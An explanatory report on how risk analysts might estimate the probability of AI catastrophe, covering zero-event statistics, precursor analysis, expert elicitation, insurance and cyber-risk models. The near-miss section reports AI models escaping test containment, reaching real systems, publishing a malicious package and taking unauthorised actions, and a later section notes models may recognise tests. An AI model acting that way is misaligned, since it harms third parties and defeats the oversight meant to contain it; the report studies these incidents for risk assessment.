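Some decisions about AI need a probability, and governments cannot wait for a record of AI catastrophes to build up. Risk analysts faced the same problem with reactor meltdowns and terrorist attacks. When they have no base rate, they work from years without a disaster, near misses, expert judgement or insurers' estimates of losses.

### Statistics of events that have not happened

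Dividing zero catastrophes by any number of years gives a risk of zero. Engineers have the same difficulty with parts that have never failed. Adams (2017), in *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a short NASA guide, gives a common remedy, which is to add half a failure to the count and one to the number of trials. With no events in *n* years, the estimate is:

p = 0.5 / (n + 1) per year

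The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. The analyst starts from a "Jeffreys prior", a spread of beliefs about the probability that is meant to contain very little information, and updates it on *n* years without the event. The average of the updated beliefs is 0.5/(n + 1).

To use the formula for AI, an analyst has to decide which years to count. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so people have used such systems for four years without an AI catastrophe. That gives 0.5/5, or 10% a year. The first general-purpose electronic computers date from the mid-1940s, and 80 years of computing without an AI catastrophe give 0.5/81, or about 0.6% a year. Someone who counted the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed would get about one in 600,000 a year. All three estimates rest on the fact that no AI catastrophe has happened, and they differ only in the reference class.

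Statisticians also disagree about the formula, but this matters less:

| Method | No event in 4 years | No event in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, 0.5/(n + 1) | 10% | 0.6% |
| All probabilities equally likely at the start, 1/(n + 2) | 17% | 1.2% |
| A third of an event, (1/3)/n | 8% | 0.4% |
| Upper 95% bound | 53% | 3.7% |

The last row gives the highest yearly probability that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no event. The other three methods give best estimates, which differ by a factor of two or three within each column. These estimates are 14 to 20 times as high in the 4-year column as in the 80-year column. *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011, in the journal *Risk Analysis*) argued that three standard ways of handling zero events are "unduly pessimistic" and proposed an alternative. That alternative may be useful for pumps, but it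 provides no way to decide which years to count for AI.

Neither reference class is good. The 80-year class consists mostly of machines that could not have caused a catastrophe however they were used, so their safe years are hardly evidence about current AI. The four-year class is more relevant, but it includes models far weaker than those of late 2026. An analyst who counts only systems capable of a takeover may have no years to count, and with n = 0 the formula gives 50%, which is the mean of the Jeffreys prior and reflects no evidence. The formula also ignores what the event is, so the same four years would give a 10% chance that the Moon will vanish next year.

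David Mandel, a psychologist who works on defence research in Canada, considers the risk of extinction from AI an extreme case of the reference class problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023), he says that no closely matching class exists, so people on both sides argue from loose analogies. He is therefore not surprised that their estimates vary so much.

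An analyst might choose the highest estimate to be cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can backfire when the estimate is used in a further calculation. Suppose an analyst takes the 10% yearly chance from the four-year class and treats it as fixed for the next ten years. The chance of a catastrophe in that time is then 65%. But if the analyst allows for uncertainty about the rate, so that each further safe year would lower it, the same starting beliefs give 45%. The article recommends being candid rather than cautious, by building everything the analyst knows into the starting beliefs. For AI, that means including arguments about what the systems can do and how people will use them, so the analyst is again relying on judgements like Carlsmith's.

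### Near misses as data

Reactor analysts learn more from an uneventful record by looking at how close each year came to an accident. The group that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 recommended this. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its precursor programme in summer 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island. The programme's first major report, in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979.

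In the storage tank example from the first section, a stuck valve causes an overflow only if the protection also fails, which has a probability of 6.9%. If the protection works, the event doesn't appear in an ordinary accident record, but a precursor analyst scores it at 6.9%, the chance that it would have become an overflow. The analyst can also score a fault that led to no incident. Suppose inspectors discover that the level sensor wasn't working during the last ten fillings. The chance of an overflow in that period was about 9.6% instead of the usual 0.7%, and the fault's score is the difference, about nine percentage points.

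NRC staff do the same for core damage, using computer models of each plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that they screen the event reports operators have to submit and calculate the probability of core damage for those that look serious. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, as "important" at one in 10,000 and as "significant" at one in 1,000. An older NRC report counted 138 precursors in a decade. The most recent significant one at that time dated from 2002, when inspectors found several faults at once at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Analysts therefore had 138 events to learn from, though they could have learned almost nothing from counting meltdowns.

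Between July and October 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents that look like candidates for this treatment. OpenAI made the first disclosure in July. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reports that an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic began to search its own records two days after the disclosure, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. One Claude model had gained access to an organisation's production database. Another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

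Anthropic's later account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in security tests that the same outside partner had built. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The same post mentions a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

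In the NRC's terms, the misconfiguration would be a degraded condition, since a barrier was missing before anything went wrong, and the intrusions would be initiating events. The four Anthropic cases share a partner and a fault, so an analyst should probably count them as one failed barrier that models encountered four times. Four independent failures would be evidence that such barriers fail more often.

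Whether the incidents count as precursors depends on which accident the analyst has in mind. For a harmful cyberattack, the malicious package was already a small accident, because it reached real systems. For an AI takeover, many further things would have had to happen, and METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. In a nuclear plant, the NRC could use its plant models to estimate the probability of the remaining steps. Barrett and Baum's fault tree is the nearest equivalent for a takeover, but it has no probabilities. One analyst might give these incidents a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a takeover, which would make them important precursors on the NRC's scale, while another might say one in a billion and leave them out. Precursor analysis cannot settle that disagreement, because it requires that probability as an input.

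The count also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is reassuring, although a first scan cut the total to 9.2 million and Claude itself reviewed those. Federal rules require reactor operators to report comparable events, whereas Anthropic found these by searching after a competitor's disclosure.

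The incidents are useful even without a score. They show that a model may keep attacking when its surroundings are real, and that one wrong setting can remove a barrier from several tests. Engineers can correct both problems without knowing the probability of a takeover.

### Weighting experts by their answers

When analysts run out of records and near misses, they ask experts. The simplest way to combine the experts' answers is to average them, which gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed a method that tests the experts before combining their answers.

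*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes how the Classical Method works. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer "seed" questions whose answers only the analyst knows. They answer with ranges, and the analyst scores each expert on calibration (how well the ranges match the truth) and informativeness (how narrow the ranges are). An expert whose calibration falls below a chosen level gets no weight in the combined estimate.

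Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten seed questions and the true answer lies outside six of them. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries, so the analyst would probably drop this one. Suppose two others remain, one scoring 0.5 for calibration and 1 for informativeness, and the other scoring 0.1 and 2. Multiplying each pair gives 0.5 and 0.2, so the first expert gets 71% of the weight and the second gets 29%, despite giving narrower ranges.

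*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) is a fairly typical use of the method. It tested its experts on past changes in food prices, then asked them about future ones. Past prices are a sensible test because they come from the same market as the prices being forecast.

The evidence that Cooke's weights beat a plain average is good but biased in their favour. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and a colleague, Goossens, compared the two in 45 cases, and that Cooke's weights scored higher in 44. But the scores came from the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights, so the comparison does not show how well the weights work on new questions.

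Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe using Cooke's method. The July 2026 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* applies the method to AI, but it uses language models as the experts and pools their answers, so its results have no bearing on how dangerous the models are. Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, and their advantage was clearest when some of the models were unreliable.

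Seed questions are hard to find for AI catastrophe. The best ones concern future events in the experts' own field, and these are also hard to write. An analyst could easily ask AI experts to predict AI systems' test scores next year, but an expert who predicts those well may have no special insight into whether an AI would seize power or whether people could stop it.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

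*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, reports a large Delphi study that used no seed questions. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

The experts considered 24 risks over five years. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

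| Risk | No new measures (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five remained above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%. The measures cut the chance from 17% to 9% for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human goals, the category closest to AI takeover.

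Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as "catastrophic" if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. That threshold is fairly low; the book that Baum reviewed in 2009 used 10 million deaths or $10 trillion. Axios reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but an expert could have reached 20% by thinking mainly of financial losses. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. The study therefore mixes risks that have some base rate, such as cybercrime, with others that have none.

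It is also wrong to add the figures up or combine them as if they were independent. Eighteen risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but a 10% chance if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined risk, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

The choice of panel may have pushed the estimates up. Panelists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions panelists from banks and other large companies, universities, governments, and the British and Korean AI safety institutes. The researchers invited 826 people they found in their own database or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. Another 109 apparently came through professional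 networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Someone who has chosen to study AI-enabled weapons, and volunteers to answer questions about them, is likely to be more worried about them than most.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their experts are not proven forecasters. The intervals in the table show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They account for neither problem, and would be narrow even if all such experts shared the same mistake. The experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes, especially for risks without a historical record. Three rounds of discussion made the reasons for the disagreement clearer but did not resolve it.

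### The forecasting tournament

According to Mandel, the 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were 32 AI experts, 48 experts on other existential risks and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records at predicting ordinary events over short periods. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed more among themselves than the other groups did.

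The groups were closer on how AI compares with other dangers. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear technology at 0.074% and nuclear experts put it at 0.55%, so superforecasters and specialists both rated AI just over five times as likely as nuclear technology to end humanity. A government that wanted only to rank the two dangers would have got the same answer from either group.

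By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups had underestimated AI progress and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
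|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An earlier experiment also supports this. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt began collecting forecasts of AI test scores, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on one platform underestimated progress the most. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

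The four outcomes in the table are closer to a single observation than to four independent ones, because general progress in language models raised all four scores. Any one row favours the AI experts' view of AI by between two and four to one, whereas four independent outcomes would favour it by about 65 to 1. The outcomes are also evidence about how fast AI improves, so they don't show that the experts are probably right about extinction too. Someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control of the result.

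The rest of the review is even less help in choosing between the groups. Across all subjects, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change or a rule that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

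The review also tested an assumption close to the one behind Cooke's method, that people who do well on checkable questions can be trusted more on the others. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore not systematically raise or lower the estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a good record on other questions cannot show who exaggerates rare dangers, and the tournament's results so far support them. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and the organisers hope the results will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views of the long-term risks.

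### Insurers and prescribed scenarios

Insurers have reason to estimate rare losses, because a company that gets them badly wrong may be unable to pay its claims. For terrorism, the US government gives insurers a scenario and asks what it would cost them. In one recent exercise, a car bomb spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions specified the size of the bomb, the wind and the area affected. Each insurer had to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

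No such attack had happened in Atlanta or anywhere else, but an insurer knows which buildings and employers it covers in the affected area. The exercise does not need a base rate because it does not estimate how likely the attack is.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a similar exercise for frontier AI. An agency, which could be a public body, non-profit or insurer, would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a poison and releases it on the New York subway. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate the event's probability and the losses it would cause, also taking account of real incidents. The agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the story, then repeat the process with a new one.

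Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has. Each new story moves an event from the third group to the second. They want this to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Their approach is also more active than Kaplan and Garrick's use of a category called "other", because its aim is to find out what that category contains. They want the storytellers and underwriters to work independently. They also think the process could reduce excessive fear, since a vague worry may look less likely once someone has to write down every step.

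The proposal's weakness is that it requires an estimate of the probability. In the simplest insurance model, expected yearly loss is the yearly frequency of an event multiplied by its average cost. Suppose two underwriters agree that an AI-enabled attack would cost $200 billion. If one thinks it happens once in 1,000 years and the other once in 100,000, their expected losses are $200 million and $2 million a year. They have good data on the cost and almost none on the frequency, so detailed work on the cost hardly narrows the range. Detailed scenarios can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less probable, yet people often find a detailed story easier to believe. Even so, the exercise could show which catastrophes a company or a city is least able to absorb, and estimates of the losses may be enough for that.

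Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the United States and reports that no product from the regulated standard market replaces the lost cover. His *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) describes a standard exclusion clause in general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by outsiders. His *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reports that most insurers have not said whether they cover AI, which could leave businesses and insurers arguing over claims.

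These exclusions show that some insurers do not want to carry AI liabilities at the prices of their existing policies. They do not prove that insurers fear a catastrophe, because the reasons may be ordinary, such as unsettled law, too few past claims, or the fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) mentions uses of AI such as writing marketing material and screening job applicants. An insurer can want to avoid lawsuits over those uses without having any opinion about an AI takeover.

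An exclusion also means that the loss has no premium, the one figure that might have helped outsiders estimate its probability. If an insurer charged $2 million a year to cover a $100 million loss, outsiders could infer that it thought the chance of paying out in full was probably below 2% a year. No insurer would have a reason to price human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

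## Which quantitative tools from nuclear and aerospace safety have been adapted to AI?

Analysts can estimate how likely the smaller events that would make up an AI catastrophe are, even without an accident record or an insurance premium. Barrett and Baum left that step for later. Since 2023, several research groups have adapted more of the profession's tools to AI, and some have also made numerical estimates, mainly for cyberattacks.

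### Ten techniques for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett (2023), who worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the first broad list of techniques in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They started from an international standard on risk assessment, added popular techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and kept ten that could deal with rare, extreme events affecting society as a whole.

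| Technique | What a company would use it for | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Imagining possible futures and looking for risks in them | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Working back from a harm to its sources by repeatedly asking "why?" | Recommended |
| Typologies and taxonomies | Sorting risks into categories, which can reveal gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Drawing causes, consequences and their interactions | Recommended |
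| Delphi technique | Collecting and combining experts' forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Estimating how events make one another more or less likely | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Showing which controls prevent a harm and which limit it | Recommended |
| STPA | Finding ways in which controls may not have the intended effect | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Letting staff evaluate the risks of routine decisions | Encouraged |
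| Risk matrices | Ranking risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

The top three rows list methods for finding risks, the middle five for understanding them, and the last two for deciding whether they are acceptable. Fault trees and event trees are missing because Koessler and Schuett left out methods that engineers had developed for hardware reliability. They also thought that these trees might be too simple on their own to analyze a catastrophe with political and economic causes, though variations on them could be very useful.

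Koessler and Schuett expected risk professionals to find their list of techniques obvious, and warned that the techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI. But they thought AI companies should still look at what other industries do. In a survey they cite, 98% of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed that these companies should assess risks before deploying a model.

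A company could follow most of this advice without producing a number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have often developed the two halves of risk modelling separately, with some describing scenarios and others estimating quantities. Three later methods try to combine them.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

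A reactor analyst can list pumps and valves and look up how often each one fails, but modern AI systems have no such parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the problem to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Their method, PRA for AI, therefore starts with "aspects" of the system instead of components.

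There are four kinds of aspect. Capabilities are what the AI can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows about a subject such as virology. Affordances are the opportunities its surroundings give it, such as internet access. Impact domains are the areas of life where it could do harm. Assessors go through the aspects and ask what could go wrong if the AI were very good at something or bad at it. They also look for combinations. Knowledge of virology, for example, is more worrying in a system that can also order laboratory supplies.

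The assessors then trace pathways from these aspects to harm, working forwards from an aspect to its possible effects and backwards from a harm to whatever would make it possible. This resembles combining an event tree with a fault tree. They also consider how a harm could grow on the way, for instance if an adversary exploited it.

Finally, they score the severity and likelihood of each scenario and record their evidence and assumptions. They use broad bands, because Wisakanto and colleagues think that precise probabilities make little sense for events with hardly any history. A workbook combines the scores into a report card. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the suggested formula for likelihood:

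P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor puts the first factor between 10% and 100%, the second between 1% and 10%, and the third between 10% and 100%. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.01%, and multiplying the high ends gives 10%, so three bands that each span a factor of ten produce a result that spans a factor of a thousand. A range that wide may accurately reflect what anyone knows, but a company could hardly use it to decide whether to release a model.

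The bands are more useful for sorting a long list of hazards into those that need urgent work and those that can wait, though the list may be too long even for this. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming". The formula's middle factor is misuse, so an assessor worried about an AI acting on its own goals would need to replace that factor.

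### Scenario models in six steps

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, deal with the length of the list by modelling a few representative scenarios in detail. Their method has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this produced 560 combinations. They drop the unrealistic ones and favour those that are common in past incidents or in which AI seems likely to help.
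2. **Build a risk model for each scenario.** It contains the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage from a successful attack. Analysts usually split the probability into the stages of the attack, such as getting into a network and then stealing data.
3. **Set a baseline.** They estimate every quantity for attackers who get no real help from AI, using incident reports, crime statistics and expert review.
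4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** These are mostly benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.
5. **Estimate the uplift, meaning what AI adds.** Experts consider one test task at a time. If this were the hardest task an AI could reliably solve, how likely would an attacker using that AI be to succeed at a given stage? They answer for about five levels of difficulty, discuss their answers and then revise them.
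6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Engineers call this a Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth step is the most original. Once the experts have linked test scores to risk, analysts can estimate a new AI model's risk from its scores without assembling the experts again. Because frontier AI changes quickly, this would be a real advantage if the link were reliable.

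In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the group had tried the idea on a single stage of a cyberattack. The group assumed that attackers without AI create working malware in 25% of attempts. Cybersecurity experts estimated that the AI models of early 2025 raised this to between 30% and 35%, and that an AI able to solve every task in the benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The experts disagreed widely.

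Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review catches mistakes in the baseline. They secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and showed all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved one expert, large errors, and a field he knew well.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe one type of cyberattack, before and after attackers gain access to a capable AI.

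| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Loss from each success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $81 million |

The baseline loss is 200 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $20 million. None of the four quantities rises by more than 50%, but together the increases multiply the loss by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2, or about four. A company that tested only whether its AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would find a 50% increase and miss most of the added risk. This is a good reason to model the whole chain instead of relying on a test of one ability.

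Errors in the quantities also multiply together, as they do in Carlsmith's estimate. Setting all four quantities 50% too high would overstate the total by a factor of five, which is more than the effect of AI in this example.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. As indicators, they used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

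For each scenario, they compared expected yearly losses at three levels of AI ability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. They assumed that attackers could use the AI without restrictions and that defenders did not improve their methods in response.

The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated total in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing. The hypothetical AI raised the estimates significantly further. AI affected both the number of attacks and their quality, and none of the four quantities explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

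Most of these results depend on AI-generated estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

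The researchers could compare human and simulated experts on the small-business scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Multiplying the estimates together can easily produce such a gap. If the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and dollars lost were each 70% lower, their total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3% of the human figure.

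Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The human experts weren't always careful, either. One estimated that a quantity would be only a third of its baseline with AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

The two falling totals also need some care. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues trace part of the fall to the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The study calculates the average of some quantities from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

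average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline loss is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $21 million, with an average of $5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at $2 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average drops to $2 million, and the estimated risk falls by 60%.

The study's largest increase, for phishing, has a different weakness. Phishing depends on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests, so the indicators are poorly suited to that scenario.

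Murray and colleagues rightly advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The figures for the AI of October 2025 are also out of date. The study is more useful as a record of where experts disagree and as a first guide to which stages of an attack deserve more research.

It also has limited bearing on catastrophe. The simulation shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly losses. To show how bad a single year could be, analysts would need something like Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates risk when a few rare events cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those events separately.

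### When the quantities rise together

The worked example treated each quantity as a single known number. In reality an analyst would be unsure of the quantities, and it would matter whether they tend to be high or low together.

In the case with AI, 300 attackers make 4,500 attempts a year and 3% succeed. Suppose instead that the number of attempts is equally likely to be 1,500 or 7,500, and the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The averages are still 4,500 and 3%, and each success still costs $600,000.

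| Attempts | Success rate | Yearly loss | Probability if independent | Probability if they rise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1% | $9 million | 25% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 5% | $45 million | 25% | 0% |
| 7,500 | 1% | $45 million | 25% | 0% |
| 7,500 | 5% | $225 million | 25% | 50% |
| **Expected loss** | | | **$81 million** | **$117 million** |

If the two quantities are independent, the expected loss is $81 million, as before. If they always rise and fall together, it is $117 million, and the chance of the worst outcome doubles. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, because an AI that makes attacks easier is also likely to make them more successful, and success attracts more attackers.

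Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem. Their experts estimate the chance of success at each stage assuming the earlier stages succeeded, as Carlsmith did with his six claims. Each simulation run also takes all its values from one expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about several quantities, those estimates stay together. But they do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, which they name as a limitation.

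Adding such links takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45. Analysts rarely have data on any of these pairs. Most current risk models of AI therefore assume that the quantities are independent, although Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is seldom justified.

### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

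A Bayesian network is one way to represent such links. The analyst draws a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity influences another. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the states of the nodes pointing to it.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using these networks to decide when an AI model has crossed a risk threshold (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026). They first compared AI companies' published cyber thresholds and found that most companies used yes-or-no limits and undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few gave numbers. The AI company Magic, for example, referred to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early OpenAI framework would have counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations,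 but OpenAI later removed that figure.

A small network can represent the cyberattack example. The top node is the AI's ability, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. Arrows run from it to the number of attempts and the success rate. If the AI is strong, there are 7,500 attempts and 5% succeed, for a loss of $225 million. If it is weak, there are 1,500 attempts and 1% succeed, for a loss of $9 million. There is therefore a 50% chance that losses will exceed $100 million.

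Now suppose the company runs a test that a strong AI passes 90% of the time and a weak one passes 20% of the time. If the AI passes, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(strong | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

If the AI passes the test, the expected loss rises from $117 million to about $186 million. If it fails, the probability that it is strong drops to 11% and the expected loss to $33 million. If a regulator had set a limit of a 20% chance of losing more than $100 million, the AI would be over the limit before the test, further over it after a pass, and under it after a fail. Society has to decide whether 20% is the right limit, because that can't be calculated from the network.

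Analysts can also use a network in reverse, to infer the likely causes of an observed loss. They can change one input at a time to find out which matters most, or add a defence and see how far the risk falls. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks for their calculations, but follow one type of attack at a time. Jackson and colleagues want to include attackers, defences and AI abilities in a network that shows how close society is to a threshold. They illustrate their approach with phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold.

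They prefer these networks to fault trees, which they consider too static for AI systems that keep changing. They also cite encouraging examples from fields with little data, including ship collisions and chemical accidents in which one failing unit sets off another. These examples are only partly reassuring, because engineers can inspect a chemical plant to see which tanks stand next to each other, while nobody has a comparable map of how AI, criminals and their victims affect one another.

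The networks can also become too large to manage. A node with three influences, each either present or absent, needs probabilities for eight combinations. With ten influences it needs 1,024, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders continually responding to each other.

### Problems the 2026 workshop could not solve

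Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed these methods. The report's eleven authors include developers of all three methods, so it is not an outside review, but it openly describes the methods' weaknesses.

Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI might fail, so analysts can model only some of them, even in cybersecurity, which has good catalogues of attacks. Participants therefore suspected that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a danger is large enough to need attention, but not that a company's risk is below a threshold.

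Participants also worried about benchmarks. AI models may recognise that they are being tested, and developers may train for the test or report only some results. Once the best models solve nearly all of a benchmark, it is saturated, and scores stop rising even if the models become more dangerous. This is a serious problem for the SaferAI method, which uses benchmark scores to estimate what AI adds. Participants broadly agreed that researchers should design benchmarks for particular risk scenarios.

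The baseline may also disappear, because as more attackers use AI for ordinary work, fewer recent attacks will have been made without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers may then have to measure AI's effect directly, with human uplift studies.

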